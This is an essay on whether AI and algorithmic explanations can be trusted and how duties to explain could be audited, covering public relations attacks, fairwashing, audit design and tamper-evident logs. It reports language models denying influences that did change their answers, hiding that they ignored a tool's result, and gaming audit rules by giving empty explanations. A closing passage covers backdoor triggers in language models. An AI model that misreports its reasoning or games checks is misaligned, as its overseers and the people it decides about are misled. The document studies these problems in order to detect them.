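Anna can rely on an explanation to the extent that she can check it without trusting the model, for example by opening a web page that it cites. A log of the model's actions would also help, but it can mislead. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that gave the correct answer to a sum without disclosing that it had ignored a calculator's wrong result. A log would have shown that the model used the calculator, and a reader would naturally have assumed that the answer came from the calculator.

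When a current model repeatedly makes a simple decision, such as sorting patients or applicants by a few known facts, its explanation gives a better idea of its criteria than no explanation would. The explanation is much weaker evidence of how the model decided a single case, especially one that involves a moral judgement. Someone who wants to know whether her age affected a decision would learn more from having the model decide the same case again with a different age.

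If ChatGPT tells Anna that her saved memories didn't affect its advice, she should put very little weight on the denial. It may be true, but models have denied being influenced by hints that demonstrably changed their answers. She also can't expect a true description of how the model worked something out, as the example of adding 36 and 59 showed.

How far this applies to the latest models is unclear, because most of the detailed experiments used older ones and developers publish only some of their measurements. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's own scores for unfaithful reasoning were improving in its more powerful models, while OpenAI's documentation suggested that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations.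 The companies measure faithfulness differently, so outsiders cannot tell from these figures whose model explains its reasoning most faithfully.

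## How a duty to explain could be made checkable

A bank can give Ben a reason that fits everything he knows about his application while hiding the real one. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that nobody can rule this out from a single explanation if the company keeps its system private.

### The bouncer problem

A nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour can't admit this, so he might tell a man wearing white shoes that the club doesn't allow them. The man has no way to show that his shoes had nothing to do with the decision.

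A company can do the same in two steps. It first decides about a person with its real model, which uses data the company would rather not mention. It then builds a second model that uses only acceptable data and reaches the same decision about that person, and explains that model instead. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack. A suitable second model always exists, since it could be a rule that refuses this one person and accepts everybody else. Many other suitable models are more plausible, because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on the acceptable data give the required answer for any one person.

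The attack works even if every fact the company states about the person is correct. A company trying to deceive people could easily avoid TikTok's mistake of citing comments that an account had never posted.

It takes other cases to expose the company. Suppose a bank refuses everyone over 60 but says it considers only income and time at the current address:

| Applicant | Income | Years at address | Age | Decision | Reason given |
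|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $48,000 | 2 | 64 | Refused | Too short a time at address |
| David | $31,000 | 12 | 67 | Refused | Income too low |
| Emma | $55,000 | 2 | 34 | Approved | None |
| Frank | $48,000 | 2 | 41 | Approved | None |

Carla has lived at her address for only two years, so the reason the bank gave her seems plausible. David's case doesn't help her, because he got a different reason that fits him equally well. Emma moved just as recently and got a loan, but the bank can say that her higher income made up for it. Frank also got a loan, and he matches Carla on both income and time at address. No rule based only on those two factors could refuse Carla and approve Frank, so unless the bank changed its rules between the two decisions, it must have used something else.

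Every model that depends on a hidden factor produces at least one contradictory pair like this, but finding it can take a long search. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive details between customers. Swapping employment, sex and personal status, age and foreign status together changed the prediction in 4.25% of cases. Swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They calculate that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. Those numbers give a 99.9% chance of finding a contradiction; the 99% chance that the paper mentions would take only about 107 and 1,700. Either way, Ben can't apply for a hundred loans, and a company can block anyone who sends too many requests.

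A bank that refused everybody over 60 would be much easier to catch, since nearly any pair like Carla and Frank would reveal the rule. A hidden factor is hardest to catch when it changes only a few decisions.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a user can't verify one of Facebook's ad explanations by reading it, though they describe the result as a formal proof that the explanations cannot be trusted. Buying ads with known targeting, as Andreou and colleagues did, is still a way to check them.

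### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations written after a decision are of little use when the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's. A bank that expects a refused credit applicant to sue, for example, would prefer to give a reason she can't contest, while an engineer repairing the credit model has every reason to look for the real cause.

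The bank can choose among many defensible explanations without inventing one. Bordt and colleagues used the same German data and an ordinary credit model, and for each customer they found more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the prediction. They also applied four standard explanation methods to a single prediction about someone's income, and the methods disagreed about which factor mattered most. The choice of comparison group, which decided the main reason in Ben's notice, could move almost all the weight from one factor to another.

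They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. They are right about how much each factor contributed, because that depends on the method used to measure it. But there is a definite answer to whether Anna would have got her loan with a different postcode, and anyone with access to the model can find it by changing the postcode and running the model again. However, the bank chooses which of many true answers she hears. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group and tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income.

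A company can also disguise a whole model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly reproduce an unfair model's decisions but look fairer. One model predicted who earned more than $50,000, and the shares of men and women it placed in that group differed by 13 percentage points. The program found a rule list that agreed with the model on about 91% of people but had a gap of under 6 points.

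Answering complaints one at a time was even easier. For each of 2,634 women whom the model put in the lower group, the program found rules that gave the same result and showed no gap among similar people. Rule lists written for a group of complainants tended to fit other people slightly less well, so a company might struggle to keep its explanations consistent as more people complained.

### Naming the process and the party

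The least demanding proposal is to make companies state what they are explaining. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful without an explicit "reference object". For a credit decision, this would be the logic of the model that made it, and for a chatbot that answers from documents, it would be those documents. The company could then simplify its explanation, but the reference object would have to support every reason it gave.

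Meta would have to add one sentence to Ben's notice from the garden centre, stating that it described only the advertiser's settings. That would at least alert him that Meta's own selection was missing. But a company free to choose which process to explain would probably give an accurate explanation of its least revealing one. The law would therefore have to specify the process, and for ads it would have to state explicitly that the explanation must include delivery.

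Several parties influence what an AI assistant says. If a shop's chatbot recommends a mattress to Anna, the cause may lie in the developer's training, the shop's instructions or something she said. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides record-keeping for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, between developers and deployers. Developers build the logs, including a record of how retrieved information influenced decisions, and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did. Deployers adapt the logs to their own use and protect them from tampering.

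An explanation could follow the same division: "You told me that your mattress is fifteen years old. The shop has instructed me to suggest its own products." The shop would probably object that its instructions are confidential. The developer often couldn't supply its part, because nobody can trace most of what a model learned in training.

### A required level of accuracy

A law could instead require that, say, 95% of a company's explanations pass a test. Companies would then know what "meaningful" meant, and a regulator could check a sample. But someone would first have to choose the test, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

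Suppose a model gives Anna a risk score of 90 out of 100, and the bank could cite either an unpaid bill or her recent move. With invented figures:

| Reason cited | Score if this were her only bad mark | Score without this bad mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | 60 | 80 |
| Recent move | 30 | 65 |

One way to test an explanation is to keep only the cited fact and measure how much of the score remains. On this test the unpaid bill is the better explanation, because it produces a score of 60 by itself. Another way is to remove the cited fact and measure how far the score falls. On this test the recent move is better, because the score drops by 25 points without it and by only 10 without the bill. Both results are correct. They differ because, in this model, a move adds little to the score by itself but a lot when the person also has high card debts.

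Shanklin and colleagues think an explanation's purpose should help decide which measure to use. They examine a procedure that an American bank proposed for picking the reasons in its credit notices, and find that the setting justifies some of the bank's choices but does not settle others. A single accuracy standard for all AI systems therefore looks unworkable, but one for credit refusals might be feasible.

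When an AI system explains a refusal, a regulator could test whether the explanation helps the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and applies again, the agency refuses it because of the home.

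Arunkumar tested 20 language models on cases with several grounds for refusal. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would still have left the applicant with a refusal. Checking whether the reasons were correct identified these explanations no better than chance. The most capable models gave explanations that people could use in 92–99% of cases, and asking for every applicable rule improved most of the other models. The test is exact because the eligibility rules are written down, but nobody has such rules for an ad auction or a chatbot's advice.

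Legislators could also require explanations that are impossible to give. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) points out that a complex system may have no explanation that meets both a given limit on complexity and a given standard of accuracy. A law that set both for every system would leave some companies unable to comply.

How a tester picks the sample also matters. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that checking only the factors an explanation lists, by changing each one to see whether the answer changes, rewards omission, because an explanation that lists nothing is never checked. Five commercial language models, told the payoffs explicitly, switched almost every time between honest reports and empty ones as the checking rule changed. Giving a bonus for each listed factor would instead reward listing irrelevant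 ones.

The proposed remedy is to reserve some tests for factors chosen without regard to the explanation. If a tester can test only two of five factors and sets aside a fifth of the testing for this, every factor has at least an 8% chance of being tested (0.2 × 2/5). Regulators would be wise to copy this for ad notices, because Facebook's incomplete early notices would have done well in an audit that only checked whether the listed reason was true.

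### Tests by outside researchers

A legal right to run known-input tests would let researchers submit Carla's and Frank's details to a test version of the bank's credit model and compare the results, without making false loan applications. It could also protect researchers who use invented accounts on social networks. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the legal obstacle these researchers face because they often have to hide that the accounts are fake.

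The DSA has gone further with data access than with tests, and the results so far are discouraging. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data through an official portal. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) points out that they must ask for specific data without knowing what a platform holds. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that platforms delay or refuse requests even for public data, and calls for a broader mandate. NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group, compared platforms' data access and concluded that transparency depends on corporate choice rather than technical or legal constraints.

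Researchers who run their own tests avoid some of these disputes, because they create the data themselves. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used test accounts and recorded everything TikTok and Instagram sent to the browser, without access to the platforms' internal systems. But such tests would be riskier for a bank or an AI developer than for a seller of ads, because someone who can submit enough cases can begin to copy the model or learn how to trick it.

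Companies may also recognise a test and behave better while it lasts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report on scam ads in Japan. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used in its ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads the regulators would have found.

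A dishonest company may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. In a fairness test with 200 people from each of two groups, changing two answers hides a difference of one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions. The auditor would then retrieve a few of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones were chosen. To be sure of passing, the company would have to falsify many more answers, and the auditor could catch it by comparing some of them with the answers its public service had given. They designed this method for yes-or-no decisions, and extending it to written explanations would be harder.

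### A number that leads to a record

The lack of a link between notices and library entries hampered Benzaamia and colleagues. Platforms could easily supply one by giving each notice a number that leads to a stored record of the advertiser's settings and, for regulators, the platform's own scores.

Engineers have proposed similar records for AI agents. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a strict version, in which an agent may not act unless the system can store the evidence for its decision. It cites proposals for a common log format and for "decision receipts" that would cover refusals as well as actions. These proposals are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, so these may never become standards.

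*Mandato* (2026) addresses the risk that companies will rewrite their logs. Each record includes a code calculated from its own contents and the record before it. If the company later changes or deletes a record, the codes no longer match, so an auditor can detect the change without trusting the company. The log can also store a code in place of a sensitive detail, so the company can prove the detail later without keeping all its customers' data in the log.

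Privacy remains a problem. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) explains that regulators may want to inspect a decision years later, while the company has to protect health data and the details of its model. Codes stored in the log don't help if nobody has kept the data needed to reconstruct the decision.

The more basic objection is that these methods only prove that nobody altered the record after the company saved it. If X's software logs the wrong interest, the cryptography will preserve the error. A record of the inputs to a chatbot's answer would not identify what caused the answer, but without one nobody could rerun the conversation with an input removed to see whether the answer changes.

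### Inspection by a regulator

Inspectors can see settings and source code that a company would never publish. The CJEU took the same approach to trade secrets. The public pays for the inspectors, who need enough technical skill to argue with the company's engineers.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that inspection would settle many disputes over explanations. An inspector with the source code could confirm that a bank had run a standard method properly, but not that the explanation mentioned the right factors. This limit matters less for ad targeting, where an inspector could compare the notices with the advertisers' settings.

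### Testing outcomes instead

Bordt and colleagues would rather have examiners test the decisions and ignore the explanations. Anyone who can send cases to a bank's model can compare approval rates for men and women, or resubmit Carla's application with a younger age. The bank can't influence the results by wording its reasons cleverly. This is clearly the better method for finding discrimination, and Ali and colleagues used it to find the skew in Facebook's job ads.

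However, its results describe groups. If a model treats men and women alike on average, Ben still doesn't know why it refused him, or whether it confused his record with someone else's. Testers also have to decide in advance what to look for, and they may need data on traits such as race that the company doesn't hold.

### Human review

Ben probably wants another decision most, and a right to human review could give him one. *Better Together?* (2025) offers some encouragement from a field experiment in child protection. The paper estimates that staff who used an algorithm when deciding which families to investigate showed smaller disparities between social groups than staff without it, and smaller ones than the algorithm would have produced alone. These staff were specialists making the original decision, so the result may not carry over to a bank employee handling complaints.

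Review takes time, and a company can easily fake it. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to override them, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify this. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, warns that handing doubtful cases to a person may only move the uncertainty elsewhere, unless someone is responsible for reassessing those cases and can obtain more evidence.

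*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, suggests checking reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch, and by having them write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. If the machine sometimes makes mistakes and a reviewer never overrules it, the review is not genuine. Even with a good reviewer, Ben still needs the explanation to know what to argue against.

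### The case against a duty

Building logs and test systems costs money, which is a heavier burden for small firms. People can also exploit honest explanations. If Anna learns that three years at one address would earn her 20 points, she may be tempted to give a false moving date. Competitors can collect explanations to work out how a model behaves. The record needed to check the explanation for Anna's mattress ad contains her conversation about back pain, which she might prefer OpenAI to delete.

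More seriously, Bordt and colleagues warn that an explanation can make people believe a decision was objective or justified when it wasn't, so that someone who would have complained accepts it. People trusted the empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' diet app, which suggests that it doesn't take much skill to reassure people falsely. An unchecked duty to explain could therefore be worse than none. Where society is unwilling to leave a company any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid opaque models and require simpler ones that people can inspect directly.

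### The case for imperfect explanations

Still, a specific reason commits the company to a claim that can be tested. If the bank had simply told Carla no, it could have attributed Frank's approval to anything in his file. But it said it considered only income and time at address, and Frank's approval contradicts that. A vague reason such as "based on your profile" would have given her nothing to refute, which is also a reason to require detail.

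An explanation can also be useful without being fully faithful. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations help predict the models' behaviour. They compare these explanations to the simplified models that researchers fit to complicated ones.

Auditors can learn even from a bad explanation. An attacker can tamper with a language model's training so that a hidden trigger changes how it classifies a text. In the experiments in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), the model's explanation for the changed answer often did not fit the text, and this mismatch revealed the attack. Attacks that also disguised the explanation were harder to detect. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates". A credit law could likewise let Ben hold the bank to its stated reason in court without letting the bank use that reason as proof that it had treated him fairly.
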